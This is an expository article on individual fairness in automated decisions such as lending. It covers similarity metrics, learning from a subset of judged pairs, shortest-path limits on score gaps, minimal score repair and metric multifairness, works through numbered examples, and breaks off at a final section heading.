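# Individual fairness when similarity is known for only some pairs of people

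## Treating similar people similarly, and the similarity measure this requires

Individual fairness is a standard for judging automated decisions about people, for instance in lending, hiring or university admissions. It requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 1, which is the probability that the bank grants the loan. Ana and Ben have about the same income, debt and record of late payments, and a loan officer who read both files would expect them to be about equally likely to repay. The model gives Ana 0.81 and Ben 0.58, perhaps because Ben's postcode was associated with default in past data. Ben can object that he was treated differently from Ana, whichever group he belongs to and without having to prove that 0.58 is too low.

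Checking such complaints by rule takes a number for how similar Ana and Ben are. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built the standard definition around that number. Let V be the set of people and A the set of possible outcomes, here "grant" and "refuse". A randomized classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the outcomes, and a random draw from it settles the case. A similarity metric d gives the distance d(x, y) between any two people, small when they are similar for this task. A separate measure, D, gives the distance between two distributions. The classifier is fair if, for every pair x and y in V,

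D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition because it limits the difference between two people's outcomes by the distance between them. When there are only two possible outcomes and D is total variation distance, the most common choice, the left-hand side is the gap between the two people's scores. If d puts Ana and Ben 0.05 apart, their gap of 0.23 is too large by 0.18, and the pair is a violation. Many later authors allow some slack. For example, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum add a small constant to the permitted gap in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*. This allowance is called a tolerance. The same word is used for the largest gap that someone will accept between two people judged similar when no distance between them is defined.

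Randomness matters because a rule that grants or refuses loans with certainty produces only gaps of 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart would need the same decision. Probabilities let treatment change gradually from one person to the next, but the condition then limits only the gaps in probability. If the bank takes scores that meet the condition and applies a cut-off at 0.6, an applicant at 0.61 gets the loan and one at 0.59 does not, however similar they are.

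### Fairness, accuracy and the constant classifier

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given d, and whoever uses the system chooses among them. Dwork and colleagues express that party's interest as a loss function L(x, a), which measures how undesirable it is for that party to give outcome a to person x. The task is then to minimize the expected loss, averaged over all people, subject to the Lipschitz condition on every pair. Both the expected loss and the constraints are linear in the outcome probabilities, so the task is a linear program, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

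An example with two people shows how the fairness condition increases the bank's loss. Suppose that in the bank's past data Ana repaid and Ben defaulted, and the bank counts a loss of 1 for each wrong decision. Without a fairness condition, the best scores are 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, which give no loss. With d = 0.05, their scores can differ by at most 0.05, so the best the bank can do is score Ana 0.05 above Ben, for an average loss of 0.475. If both got the same score, the average loss would be 0.5. The loss is high because Ana and Ben looked alike beforehand but turned out differently, and the condition stops the bank from scoring them as if it had known who would repay.

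The usual alternative is to equalize averages between groups, as in statistical parity, which requires that a protected group receive each outcome at the same rate as everyone else. Dwork and colleagues object that a firm can meet this standard and still treat individuals badly. It can interview unqualified members of a minority, pass over the qualified ones, and then cite the poor results to justify future discrimination. It can also show an advertisement to both groups at equal rates but choose, in one group, only people who will never want the product. Individual fairness protects a strong candidate whom the firm passed over by comparing them with an equally strong candidate who got an interview. But this protection depends on the metric d. In another of their examples, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members fall in a low-credit cluster, along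 with one in ten of everybody else. The metric places that cluster far from the rest, so a hostile advertiser can send everyone in it an insulting message without violating the Lipschitz condition, and lose nearly all its minority customers but few of its other customers.

A classifier that gives everyone the same score is fair under any metric. If the bank gives every applicant a score of 0.3, all gaps are zero, and no distance is less than zero. This kind of fairness is therefore always possible, but trivial on its own, since a bank can achieve it without reading its applicants' files. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner may choose a constant classifier, so that a solution exists whatever demands people make about pairs. Being both fair and accurate is harder, because the learner has to know which people are *dissimilar*,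 as only their scores may differ. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) similarly notes that underestimating d can reduce accuracy but never cause unfairness. If the estimate is zero for every pair, the classifier has to be constant.

### Why a full metric is rarely available

The linear program requires d(x, y) as an input for every pair of people, and a thousand people make 499,500 pairs. An expert who spent one minute on each would need 8,325 hours, about four years of full-time work. Jung and colleagues used a file of 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida, taken from the COMPAS data set, a common test bed built around a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Those defendants make almost 17 million pairs. The 43 students in the study judged 50 random pairs each, which together covered roughly one pair in 7,900. A model in use would also be applied to people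 who are not in the file.

Each judgment also takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues expect that choosing a metric could require sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the relevant field. Even where a numerical measure already exists, such as credit scores in lending, it may reflect past discrimination, and correcting for that takes human judgment. The people who design the metric may also have information that the learning algorithm lacks, such as a sensitive attribute that the law keeps out of the model, so there may be no simple formula that reproduces their distances from the learner's data.

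The quantity that the model predicts could itself serve as the measure of similarity. Two loan applicants who will both repay would then be at distance zero from each other, and both would be some distance from an applicant who will default. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, point out that this ties fairness to merit as the lender defines it, whereas a college that wants to make up for past discrimination may want fairness and merit to differ. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that a person's "quality" is itself open to dispute, so this approach shifts the disagreement from similarity to quality.

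Dwork and colleagues called access to the similarity metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework, and asked how many questions to a costly expert panel would be enough to approximate the right one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) said that finding an agreed metric would seem to require solving a fairness problem first, and that it was unclear whether individual fairness could be made practical. Progress since then has been partial. According to *FairExpand* (2025), studies of individual fairness still often assume similarity information for all pairs. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues write that expert access for a whole population is rarely realistic, and that this is why individual fairness has not been widely adopted.

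### What people can supply instead

People who cannot write down a metric can often compare two cases. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of a recruiter who knows that researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than equally good researchers in machine learning. The recruiter can compare one researcher from each field and judge them equally deserving, but would struggle to turn that knowledge into a distance formula. A pair is known if someone has judged or measured its similarity, and unknown otherwise. The judgments take several forms, which differ in how informative they are to the learner and how hard they are to give.

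A similarity judgment is most informative when it gives the distance between two people as a number. Kim and colleagues imagine a panel that assigns distances to a random sample of pairs, with errors that average to zero. Ilvento treats such numbers as the most demanding kind of judgment to request, because few people are used to producing them and keeping them consistent may get harder as the list grows.

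It is easier to judge whether two people are similar than to put a number on their similarity. Lahoti and colleagues ask "Is A similar to B with respect to the given task?" and record each yes as a link between two people in a network called a similarity graph. A link has no number attached, so someone still has to decide how large a gap it permits between the two people's scores. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) gives this decision to a separate panel. One set of judges says which pairs are similar, and another says whether a particular score gap is acceptable for a pair already classed as similar.

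Jung and colleagues let a judge say, for each pair, that the two deserve the same treatment, that A should do at least as well as B, that B should do at least as well as A, or that no constraint applies. The one-sided answers have no equivalent in Dwork and colleagues' definition, where d(x, y) limits the gap equally in both directions. If Ana must do at least as well as Ben, scores of 0.81 for Ana and 0.58 for Ben are allowed, but the reverse is a violation.

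A triplet query asks a judge whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k, so the judge doesn't have to use numbers or thresholds. Ilvento and Olson et al. both expect people to find this easier than stating distances. However, exact triplet answers show only which distances are larger, not how large they are. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave all the answers unchanged but make the permitted score gaps ten times as wide. Ilvento therefore combines many triplet queries with a small number of numerical ones.

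In the last form, an auditor judges decisions already made. Gillen and colleagues assume a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state a metric. This auditor looks at a batch of people and their scores and reports the pairs that were treated too differently, without saying by how much. In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod (2024) has the auditor object to a pair when the first person's score exceeds the second's by more than d(x, y) + α, where d(x, y) is the auditor's unstated distance between them and α sets how large an excess has to be before it counts. If the auditor objects to Ana's 0.81 and Ben's 0.58 with α = 0.03, the learner can infer that the distance is below 0.20. In Gillen and colleagues' model the auditor reports every violation, so the gap between any unreported pair was acceptable. Some later versions require only one report per batch, so unreported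 pairs may also be violations.

### Noise, disagreement and missing pairs

A learner working from such answers can be ignorant in different ways, which need different remedies. Some answers are mistakes. Olson and colleagues model these with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of comparisons, in which errors become more likely as the two distances being compared get closer to equal. If j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to name either; if their squared distances from i differ by 2, the judge names the nearer one about 88 per cent of the time. This model assumes that the answers reflect a true distance, which the learner can recover from enough of them.

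Disagreement between judges does not shrink in that way. Ilvento's main results assume that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, and that nobody's opinion changes during the questioning. Actual panels disagree. Shah had ten annotators judge similarity on 500 pairs of COMPAS defendants from each of two populations, African-American and Caucasian. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.549 and 0.512 respectively. Agreement on acceptable score gaps was lower, at 0.40 among thirty Black respondents and 0.43 among thirty white respondents. These figures reflect both carelessness and real differences of opinion, and separating the two would require asking the same person the same question twice. Some of the disagreement is probably real. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021)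 reports interviews in which people with a stake in such a system were not unanimous on individual comparisons. *Measurement and Fairness* gives a reason to expect this, describing the similarity of two people as an "essentially contested" idea with several defensible readings.

Where judges differ for such reasons, collecting more answers shows more accurately how they are divided, but somebody still has to choose a rule for acting on the disagreement. Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of stakeholders who hold it. Bechavod allows any rule under which an extra objection never turns a violation into a non-violation. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does a rule that finds a violation whenever at least one judge objects. If two judges on a panel of five object to the treatment of a pair of applicants, the second rule finds a violation and majority voting does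 not.

If nobody has asked whether two people are similar, a learner may score them very differently because no constraint prevents it. Shah notes that if a panel compares people only within their own communities, a model can give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1 without breaking any rule. If Ana and Ben belong to different communities, no constraint limits the difference between their scores unless other known pairs connect them.

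## What follows when only some pairs have been compared

Suppose nobody has compared Ana with Ben, but one judge has put Ana at a distance of 0.1 from a third applicant, Mia, and another has put Mia at a distance of 0.1 from Ben. Ana's and Ben's scores may then each differ from Mia's by at most 0.1, so they can differ from each other by at most 0.2. The bank's scores of 0.81 and 0.58 break this limit because they differ by 0.23.

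### Chains of known pairs

The same reasoning works for a whole pool of applicants. Each link in a similarity graph can be labelled with the largest gap permitted between those two people's scores. That gap is the distance judges stated or, if they only called the pair similar, the tolerance. The gap between any two people's scores cannot exceed the sum of the permitted gaps along any path that joins them, so the path with the smallest sum sets the limit.

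Let p(x, y) be the length of the shortest path between x and y, or 1 if that length is more than 1 or no path exists. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 is no limit at all. As Shah proves, a set of scores h respects every known pair exactly when

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ p(x, y) for every x and y.

The known pairs imply no stricter limit than p(x, y). If every person y gets the score p(x, y) for some fixed person x, then x scores 0 and the gap between x and y is exactly p(x, y), the most that the limit allows. These scores respect every link, because the path lengths from x to two linked people cannot differ by more than the link between them. If no path joins x and y, x scores 0 and y scores 1. A component is a set of people joined by paths to each other but to nobody else, and the known pairs place no limit on how scores in one component compare with scores in another.

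A path can also set a tighter limit than a direct judgment. Dwork and colleagues do not require their distance d to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two people is never longer than the total distance through a third. If a judge had put Ana and Ben 0.4 apart, the links through Mia would still keep their scores within 0.2 of each other.

The one-sided answers that Jung and colleagues collect also form chains, but only in one direction. If Mia must do at least as well as Ana, and Ben at least as well as Mia, then Ben must do at least as well as Ana. With a tolerance of 0.03 on each answer, Ana's score may exceed Ben's by up to 0.06, while Ben's may exceed Ana's by any amount.

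All of this assumes that the bank respects every link. Jung and colleagues' learner has a looser setting that limits only the average excess over the pairs judges saw. If judges saw 50 pairs and the permitted average is 0.01, one pair can exceed its tolerance by 0.5 if the others stay within theirs. Every limit that depends on that link then widens by 0.5.

### The smallest repair

A bank whose scores break these limits can repair them in many ways, one of which is to give everybody the same score. Shah looks for a repair that keeps the largest change to any one person's score as small as possible. That smallest possible value is

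r = ½ × max [ |h(x) − h(y)| − p(x, y) ],

where h(x) is the original score of x and the maximum runs over all pairs. If no pair is over its limit, r is 0. The half is there because a repair can move both people towards each other. Moving each by r closes a gap by 2r, so the pair with the largest excess forces somebody to move by at least half of it.

It is less obvious that a movement of r is enough for everybody at once. Shah's construction computes two numbers for each person:

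L(x) = the minimum over all y of h(y) + p(x, y)

U(x) = the maximum over all y of h(y) − p(x, y)

L(x) is the highest score that x could have without being too far above anyone's original score, and U(x) is the lowest that x could have without being too far below anyone's. If x's component contains no violation, both equal h(x). If it does, L(x) may lie below h(x) and U(x) above it, in which case no score for x fits everybody else's original score. The repair takes the midpoint:

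z(x) = ½ [L(x) + U(x)].

These midpoints respect every link, since neither L nor U can change between two neighbours by more than their permitted gap. They also stay within r of the original scores, because L(x) is at most 2r below h(x) and U(x) at most 2r above it. Computing them takes two runs of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people and links, so repairing a large pool is quick once the links exist.

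### A four-person example

Four applicants, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Judges have put A and B 0.1 apart, and B and C 0.1 apart. Nobody has compared D with anyone.

The gap between A and B is 0.1 too large, and the gap between B and C is 0.2 too large. A and C, whom nobody compared directly, exceed their limit the most. Their scores are 0.5 apart, but the path through B allows a gap of only 0.2. The excess is 0.3, which gives r = 0.15. For A, L is 0.6, the lowest of 0.9, 0.7 + 0.1 and 0.4 + 0.2. U is A's own score of 0.9, so the midpoint is 0.75. The same steps give 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C. D has no links, so D's score stays at 0.2.

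Now suppose that the true distance between C and D is 0.05. Their original gap of 0.2 was already a violation, with an excess of 0.15. The repair raises C and leaves D where it was, so the gap grows to 0.35 and the excess doubles to 0.3. The bank has satisfied every judgment it has, but the unfairness to D has become worse. If a judge had compared C with D, the shortest path from A to D would have had a length of 0.25, while the gap between them was 0.7, and r would have been 0.225.

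| | Original | Repair with C–D unknown | Repair with C–D known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Largest movement | none | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Gap between C and D | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Without the C–D judgment, D's score is 0.225 lower and C's is 0.075 higher than they would be with it. If the bank grants loans to everyone who scores 0.5 or above, it refuses both C and D under the original scores and under the repair that uses all three links. Under the repair with C–D unknown, it grants C a loan and refuses D, even though they are the two most similar people in the pool.

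D could move from 0.2 without increasing the largest movement. Shah also describes the full set of repairs that minimize the largest movement. A, B and C each have the same score in all of these repairs, but D could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. At 0.35, D would be no further from C than before the repair, but the bank has no reason to choose that value because none of its information concerns D. Shah's second criterion for choosing among the best repairs, the smallest total of squared changes, also leaves D at 0.2.

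The repair covers only a fixed pool, so scoring a new applicant needs an extra rule. The functions L and U come from a classical method for extending a function from part of a space to the whole while preserving a Lipschitz condition. *Metric spaces of walks and Lipschitz duality on graphs* (2025) gives both formulas and adds that any weighted average of the two is also a valid extension. Suppose a fifth applicant, E, is 0.1 from A and 0.1 from C, whose repaired scores are 0.75 and 0.55. E must score 0.65, the only value within 0.1 of both. If E is instead 0.05 from each of them, no score works. E's arrival has created a path of length 0.1 between A and C, who are 0.2 apart, so the bank has to change the scores of people it has already dealt with. A new applicant who has not been compared with anyone can receive any score.

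A bank could also smooth its scores over the graph without enforcing a limit on each link. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) does this by penalizing both changes to the original scores and the squared gap across each link, weighted by how similar the two people are. With all weights set to 1, the scores of A, B and C become 0.7875, 0.675 and 0.5375. The gaps shrink from 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.11 and 0.14, but both still exceed 0.1. A heavier penalty on the gaps would shrink them further. D, who has no links, again stays at 0.2.

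### Unjudged people, loose limits and long chains

D's case will be common, because few pairs are judged. Even if all 2,150 answers from Jung and colleagues' COMPAS study were pooled and each had produced a link, at least 1,529 of the 5,829 defendants would have had no link, and the file would have split into at least 3,679 components. A person without links passes any check of the known pairs, whatever their score. The usual way of recording judgments hides which pairs went unjudged. *FairExpand* records an unobserved similarity as 0, the same value as a finding of no similarity, so a learner can't tell dissimilar pairs from unjudged ones. Most people in the resulting graph have no links. Jung and colleagues' method likewise gives a weight of 0 both to pairs that nobody was asked about and to pairs on which every judge answered "no constraint".

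The missing comparisons are also unlikely to be random. Lahoti and colleagues list comparing people from diverse groups as one of the practical difficulties of collecting judgments. If judges skip those comparisons, the graph's connected components will tend to follow group lines, and the known pairs will not limit discrimination between groups, which many people would most want an individual fairness rule to prevent.

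Even inside a component, the limits may be too loose. If the true distances satisfy the triangle inequality, a path between two people is never shorter than the direct distance and can be much longer. Suppose X and Y are 0.1 apart, Y and Z are 0.1 apart, and X and Z are 0.12 apart but nobody has compared them. The path permits a gap of 0.2 between X and Z, two-thirds more than their true distance would allow.

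Research on location privacy offers a remedy for this, but it depends on a demanding condition. *Fairness Through Awareness* presents its Lipschitz condition as a generalization of differential privacy, a standard privacy guarantee for data about people. A related guarantee protects phone users by making nearby locations produce similar reports. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) enforces that guarantee on only some pairs of locations, to save computing time. If the shortest path between any two locations is at most δ times as long as the direct distance, dividing the limit on every link by δ enforces the guarantee for every pair. The guarantee concerns ratios of probabilities, but the same argument applies to score gaps. In the example, δ is 0.2/0.12, or about 1.67, and cutting the limit on both links to 0.06 keeps the scores of X and Z within 0.12 of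 each other. However, X and Y, who could fairly be 0.1 apart, may now differ by only 0.06.

A few well-chosen links can bring δ close to 1. For a map of Paris divided into 35 cells, the paper shows a sparse graph whose paths are at most 8 per cent longer than the direct distances. Its method goes through all pairs from nearest to furthest and adds a link wherever the existing path is too long, so it needs every distance in advance. A map provides them all, but when distances come from human judgments, some are missing, and nobody can compute δ without them. Between two components there is no path, so no finite δ exists.

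Chains can also be too strict. If 21 applicants are lined up by income, each a little richer than the one before, a judge might call every neighbouring pair similar and still think the poorest and the richest quite different. These judgments are consistent if "similar" means closer than some threshold, because small differences add up to a large one. But in Jung and colleagues' strictest version, two people who deserve the same treatment must have equal scores, so the 20 links force all 21 applicants to a single score. A tolerance of 0.02 per link lets the two ends differ by up to 0.4, and with a tolerance of 0.05 the chain no longer limits how far apart they can be.

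Giving the poorest and richest applicants equal scores makes the bank's predictions less accurate but doesn't violate individual fairness, because a classifier that gives everyone the same score always satisfies the definition. Ilvento notes that in many settings treating dissimilar people differently may matter as much as treating similar people similarly, but finds no straightforward way to add this requirement to the definition.

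Such conflicts become visible when judges state distances as numbers. Suppose the stated distances are 0.1 for X and Y, 0.1 for Y and Z, and 0.5 for X and Z. Any rule that respects the two short distances keeps X and Z within 0.2 of each other, so the 0.5 has no effect. This assumes that the long distance is the mistake. Perhaps the judge of X and Y was careless and the right figure was 0.4, in which case the bank is requiring X and Y to be treated too similarly.

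Correcting such data with as few changes as possible is called metric repair. Gilbert and Sonthalia (2018) show in *Generalized Metric Repair on Graphs* that, when only some distances are present, the task is easy if corrections can only lower distances, because only the longest link in each conflict can be wrong. If corrections may also raise distances, any link in the loop may be wrong, and finding the fewest changes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also warn against filling in the missing pairs with path lengths before correcting errors. One distance that is too short then affects many filled-in distances, and the number of corrections can grow in proportion to the size of the pool.

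*Structural Tractability Frontiers for Metric Repair* (Etgar, Gilbert and Tucker-Foltz, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for the problem on graphs that are close to trees, provided that the distances are small whole numbers, and proves that it stays NP-hard on graphs as regular as a grid. A panel could avoid the difficulty by choosing pairs that form a tree, with exactly one path between any two people. The judgments in a tree cannot conflict, but this also means that a mistaken one goes unnoticed.

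### Deciding before the judgments are complete

So far we have assumed that the bank knows which pairs count. Often, though, it will have to issue scores while a panel is still deciding among several possible standards. Each standard lists the protected pairs and the score gap permitted for each pair. A cautious bank would satisfy all the possible standards at once. Shah compares how far the scores must move to do this with how far they would need to move once the panel had settled on one standard.

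For example, a bank might give four people scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard protects two pairs, the first and second people and the third and fourth, by limiting the gap between their scores to 1/6. The other protects only the second and third people, with the same limit. Under either standard alone, each protected pair is 1/6 too far apart and shares no member with another protected pair, so moving its two members 1/12 towards each other is enough. If the bank commits before it knows which standard applies, it has to satisfy all three limits, which together allow a gap of at most 1/2 between the first and last scores. Those scores start 1 apart, so at least one has to move by 1/4 or more, three times the movement needed under either standard alone. Scores of 1/4, 5/12, 7/12 and 3/4 satisfy all three limits with no score moving more than 1/4.

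With n people, the factor can be as large as n − 1, but no larger. If the bank could meet each possible standard separately by moving scores by at most R, then every pair protected by any of the standards exceeds its permitted gap by at most 2R, because moving two scores by R each narrows the gap between them by at most 2R. A shortest path has at most n − 1 links, so the gap between its two ends exceeds the limit by at most 2(n − 1)R. The movement required to meet all the standards together is half the largest excess, so it is at most (n − 1)R. This movement also never exceeds 1/2, because the bank can always give everyone a score of 1/2.

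Shah obtains the extreme factor without an odd list of pairs, using an ordinary similarity measure with two features, say income and debt, where the only uncertainty is how much each should count. In a row of applicants, each differs from the previous one by one unit, alternately in income and in debt. If the panel gives income little weight, the pairs that differ only in income count as similar; if it gives debt little weight, the other pairs do. For five such applicants with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the required movement is 0.4 before the panel decides and 0.1 afterward.

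These cases need long chains of very small permitted gaps. Two scores can differ by at most 1, so a path restricts the scores at its ends only if its permitted gaps add up to less than 1. If every permitted gap is at least 0.1, such a path has at most nine links, and the factor is at most 9 however many people are in the pool. If the minimum gap is 0.05, the factor is at most 19. A panel can therefore limit the effect of its delay by not setting permitted gaps near zero.

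Shah's other cap assumes that every pair is a candidate for protection, that all protected pairs share one tolerance, that the applicants' features lie within a region of diameter D, and that the similarity measure gives no feature difference a weight above B. People who are near enough to each other are then always directly linked, so the shortest chain between two people cannot include many people who are close together. With two features and D and B both equal to 1, the factor is at most 17. The cap grows quickly with the number of features. With seven, the number Shah uses to fit similarity for COMPAS defendants, it is 4,373, which is little help for a pool of a few thousand. The cap also fails where judges compare people only within their own groups, because the direct links it requires may be missing.

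For a particular list of possible standards, the bank can compute the factor itself. Shah's rule is to count the links on the shortest path between two people, treating consecutive links from the same standard as one, because a repair that meets that standard deals with all of them together. In the four-person case just given, each link comes from a different standard than the one before it, so the count is 3.

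The same rule applies to a bank that must keep an old standard while adopting a new one. Suppose the old standard allows gaps of 1/3 between neighbours in the four-person case, and the new one protects people 1 and 2 as one pair and people 3 and 4 as another. Moving each score by 1/12 satisfies the new standard but widens the gap between 2 and 3 to 1/2, which breaks the old one. Satisfying both requires moving scores by up to 1/6, to 1/6, 1/3, 2/3 and 5/6. For one new standard, the factor is at most n/2, rounded down, because links from the old standard must separate the new ones on the path.

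The factor may overstate the movement the bank needs. In an example with six people, the factor is 2, and scores that already meet the old standard could meet the new one by moving at most 0.08. Doubling this suggests that keeping both standards might take a movement of 0.16, but Shah's exact calculation gives 0.10. A bank willing to move scores by 0.12 can therefore go ahead, though it would have waited if it had relied on the factor alone.

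### Certifying a movement budget

Further answers from the panel rule out possible standards, so for a given set of scores, the movement needed to satisfy the remaining standards never increases. The bank may not have to wait for every answer. If it has a movement budget, the largest change to anyone's score that it will accept, it only has to find out whether some repair fits that budget.

Shah answers this with confidence intervals, ranges that contain the true values with a stated probability, say 95 per cent. The bank uses the intervals for every pair's similarity and tolerance to build two graphs. The safe graph includes every pair that may be protected, at the smallest tolerance in its interval. The relaxed graph includes only pairs that are certainly protected, at the largest tolerance. If all the intervals are correct, the true standard requires at least as much movement as the relaxed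 graph and at most as much as the safe graph. If the movement for the safe graph is within budget, the safe repair satisfies the true standard. If the movement for the relaxed graph is over budget, no acceptable repair exists. If the relaxed graph is within budget but the safe graph is not, the bank needs more answers.

In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose the only open question is whether C and D are a protected pair, and that if they are, their permitted gap is 0.05. The relaxed graph requires a movement of 0.15 and the safe graph 0.225. A bank with a budget of 0.25 can use the safe repair immediately, without making D wait for a judge. A bank with a budget of 0.1 can give up immediately. It is worth asking a judge about C and D only if the budget is at least 0.15 but less than 0.225.

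Sometimes only one pair's status affects the result. Shah imagines many candidate pairs with no members in common and a tolerance of 0.1. The people in one pair have scores of 0 and 1, and everybody else has 0.5. A pair is protected if at least half of all judgments would call it similar. For the pair with scores of 0 and 1, the share is 75 per cent. For every other pair it is exactly 50 per cent, so no amount of sampling could reliably settle their status, but their status doesn't matter because their scores are already equal. Shah's formula implies that 119 judgments on the first pair are enough to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is protected and that the required movement is 0.45. This works only if the bank picks the pair before seeing any judgments. If it searches for the important pair as it collects them, its intervals have to be wider.

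Errors about which pairs are protected can do more damage than errors about tolerances. If two people have scores of 0 and 1, a tiny change in their measured distance can make them count as similar, and the required movement then jumps from 0 to almost 0.5. An error in the tolerance changes the required movement gradually, by half the error for each link on the path that determines it. If the links A–B and B–C shared one tolerance, an error of 0.01 in it would change the required movement by 0.01. On a path through the whole pool, the change could be (n − 1)/2 times the error.

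Shah uses the income and debt example to compare how many answers the two kinds of question require. In that example, all the income pairs are equally similar, and so are all the debt pairs, so judges need to look at only one pair of each kind. If judges' answers follow the curve that Shah fits to the COMPAS judgments, 382 answers are enough to identify the protected pairs with 95 per cent confidence, whether the pool has ten people or ten thousand. The bank can then give the two members of each protected pair the same score, which is fair under any tolerance, so it doesn't need to ask about tolerances. If the true tolerance is no more than half the gap between neighbours, this moves scores at most twice as far as necessary.

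Getting close to the minimum movement takes many more answers. Neighbouring scores in a pool of n people are 1/(n − 1) apart, so the tolerance is tiny, and the bank has to estimate it to within a small fraction of its value from noisy answers. The number of answers needed grows with the square of n and with the inverse square of the permitted excess. For 101 people, a repair within 10 per cent of the minimum, and judges whose log-odds of accepting a gap fall by 1 for every extra 0.1, Shah's lower bound is about 212,000 answers on average in the worst case, even if the bank already knows which pairs are protected. This figure assumes that judges are no better at telling small gaps apart than large ones, and sharper judges would reduce it. Under that assumption, a bank that can accept twice the minimum movement avoids nearly all of the questions.

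## Learning from a random sample of similarity scores

A bank can draw pairs of applicants at random and ask a panel to score how similar the two applicants in each pair are, instead of relying on whatever pairs its judges happen to have compared. Kim and colleagues work out what a learner can guarantee from such a sample if the panel's errors average to zero.

Averaging treats disagreement between panellists the same way as careless scoring. If half the panel would put Ana and Ben at distance 0 and the other half at 0.4, the distance used is 0.2. But averaging does not remove an error that the whole panel shares. If every panellist overstates the distances between members of different groups by 0.1, the bank may treat the groups 0.1 more differently than it should, however many pairs the panel scores.

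Kim and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the metric, not even the triangle inequality, so a regulator can choose whatever metric it thinks right. For loans, they suggest a metric that combines credit scores with a second measure that puts the top percentiles of every group close together, to increase lending to historically underrepresented groups. Because pairs are drawn at random, judges can't avoid comparing people from different groups. The regulator can also draw more pairs of the kinds it most wants to protect.

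### Why a sample cannot protect every pair

Suppose the panel gives similarity scores to 5,000 random pairs from a pool of 1,000 applicants. At least 494,500 pairs remain unscored, and without assumptions about the metric, any of them could be at distance 0. To be sure of meeting the Lipschitz condition everywhere, the bank would have to give both members of every unscored pair the same score. For almost any two applicants, there is a third whom the panel compared with neither of them, and both would have to match that person's score, so everybody would end up with the same score.

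If the distances satisfied the triangle inequality, known distances would limit what the unknown ones could be. For example, if one applicant were 0.5 from Mia and another 0.1 from Mia, the two would have to be at least 0.4 apart, so their scores could differ. Without the triangle inequality, we can't infer anything about one pair's distance from another's.

A single similarity score may reveal little about the true distance between the two people it describes. If panellists answer 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, the true distance is 0.2, and no single answer comes close to it. An average over hundreds of answers is much more reliable, and Kim and colleagues define a weaker fairness condition using such averages.

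### Averages over many sets of pairs

A comparison set S is any set of pairs, such as all pairs of a homeowner and a renter. Someone lists a collection C of these sets in advance. A predictor f satisfies metric multifairness if, for every S in C,

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a tolerance. The left-hand side averages the sizes of the gaps, so a gap in Ana's favour in one pair does not cancel a gap against somebody like her in another.

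If C included each pair as its own set, this would be the ordinary Lipschitz condition with a tolerance. A sample is not enough to enforce that condition, because it would contain no scores for most of the sets. Kim and colleagues therefore require every set in C to contain at least a share γ of the pairs, weighted by how often the panel would draw them. With γ = 0.05, a sample of 10,000 pairs gives each set at least about 500 scores.

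The strength of the protection depends on which sets are in C. Comparing whole demographic groups, an obvious choice, protects people only weakly, as Kim and colleagues show with a loan example. In a version of their example with numbers added, groups P and Q each make up half of the applicants, and 80 per cent of P and 20 per cent of Q are qualified for a loan. The metric puts two applicants at distance 0 if both are qualified or neither is, and at 0.6 otherwise. In a random pair with one member from each group, the chance that exactly one is qualified is 0.68, so the average distance between the groups is 0.408.

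The bank can now give everyone in P a score of 0.7 and everyone in Q a score of 0.3. The gap between the groups is 0.4, which is less than 0.408, and the gaps within each group are zero. So the scores meet the condition on all the broad demographic sets, even with no tolerance. But an unqualified member of P scores 0.4 higher than a qualified member of Q.

This shows up if C also includes the set of pairs that join a qualified member of P to a qualified member of Q. These pairs have an average distance of 0 and an average gap of 0.4. They make up 16 per cent of the pairs between the groups and 8 per cent of all pairs, which meets a requirement of γ = 0.05. If Q were a small minority, the share would be lower, but the panel could restore it by drawing half of its pairs from between the groups.

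The bank can list a great many overlapping sets without knowing beforehand which contain similar people, then use the panel's scores to find those with a small average distance. Kim and colleagues consider sets that a simple computation can pick out, for example by combining a few yes-or-no features or following a short decision tree. This is what they mean by "computationally-bounded awareness". If applicants are qualified because of something their files don't record, no set in C will isolate them, although a set based on related features may catch part of the unfairness.

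### From averages to individual pairs

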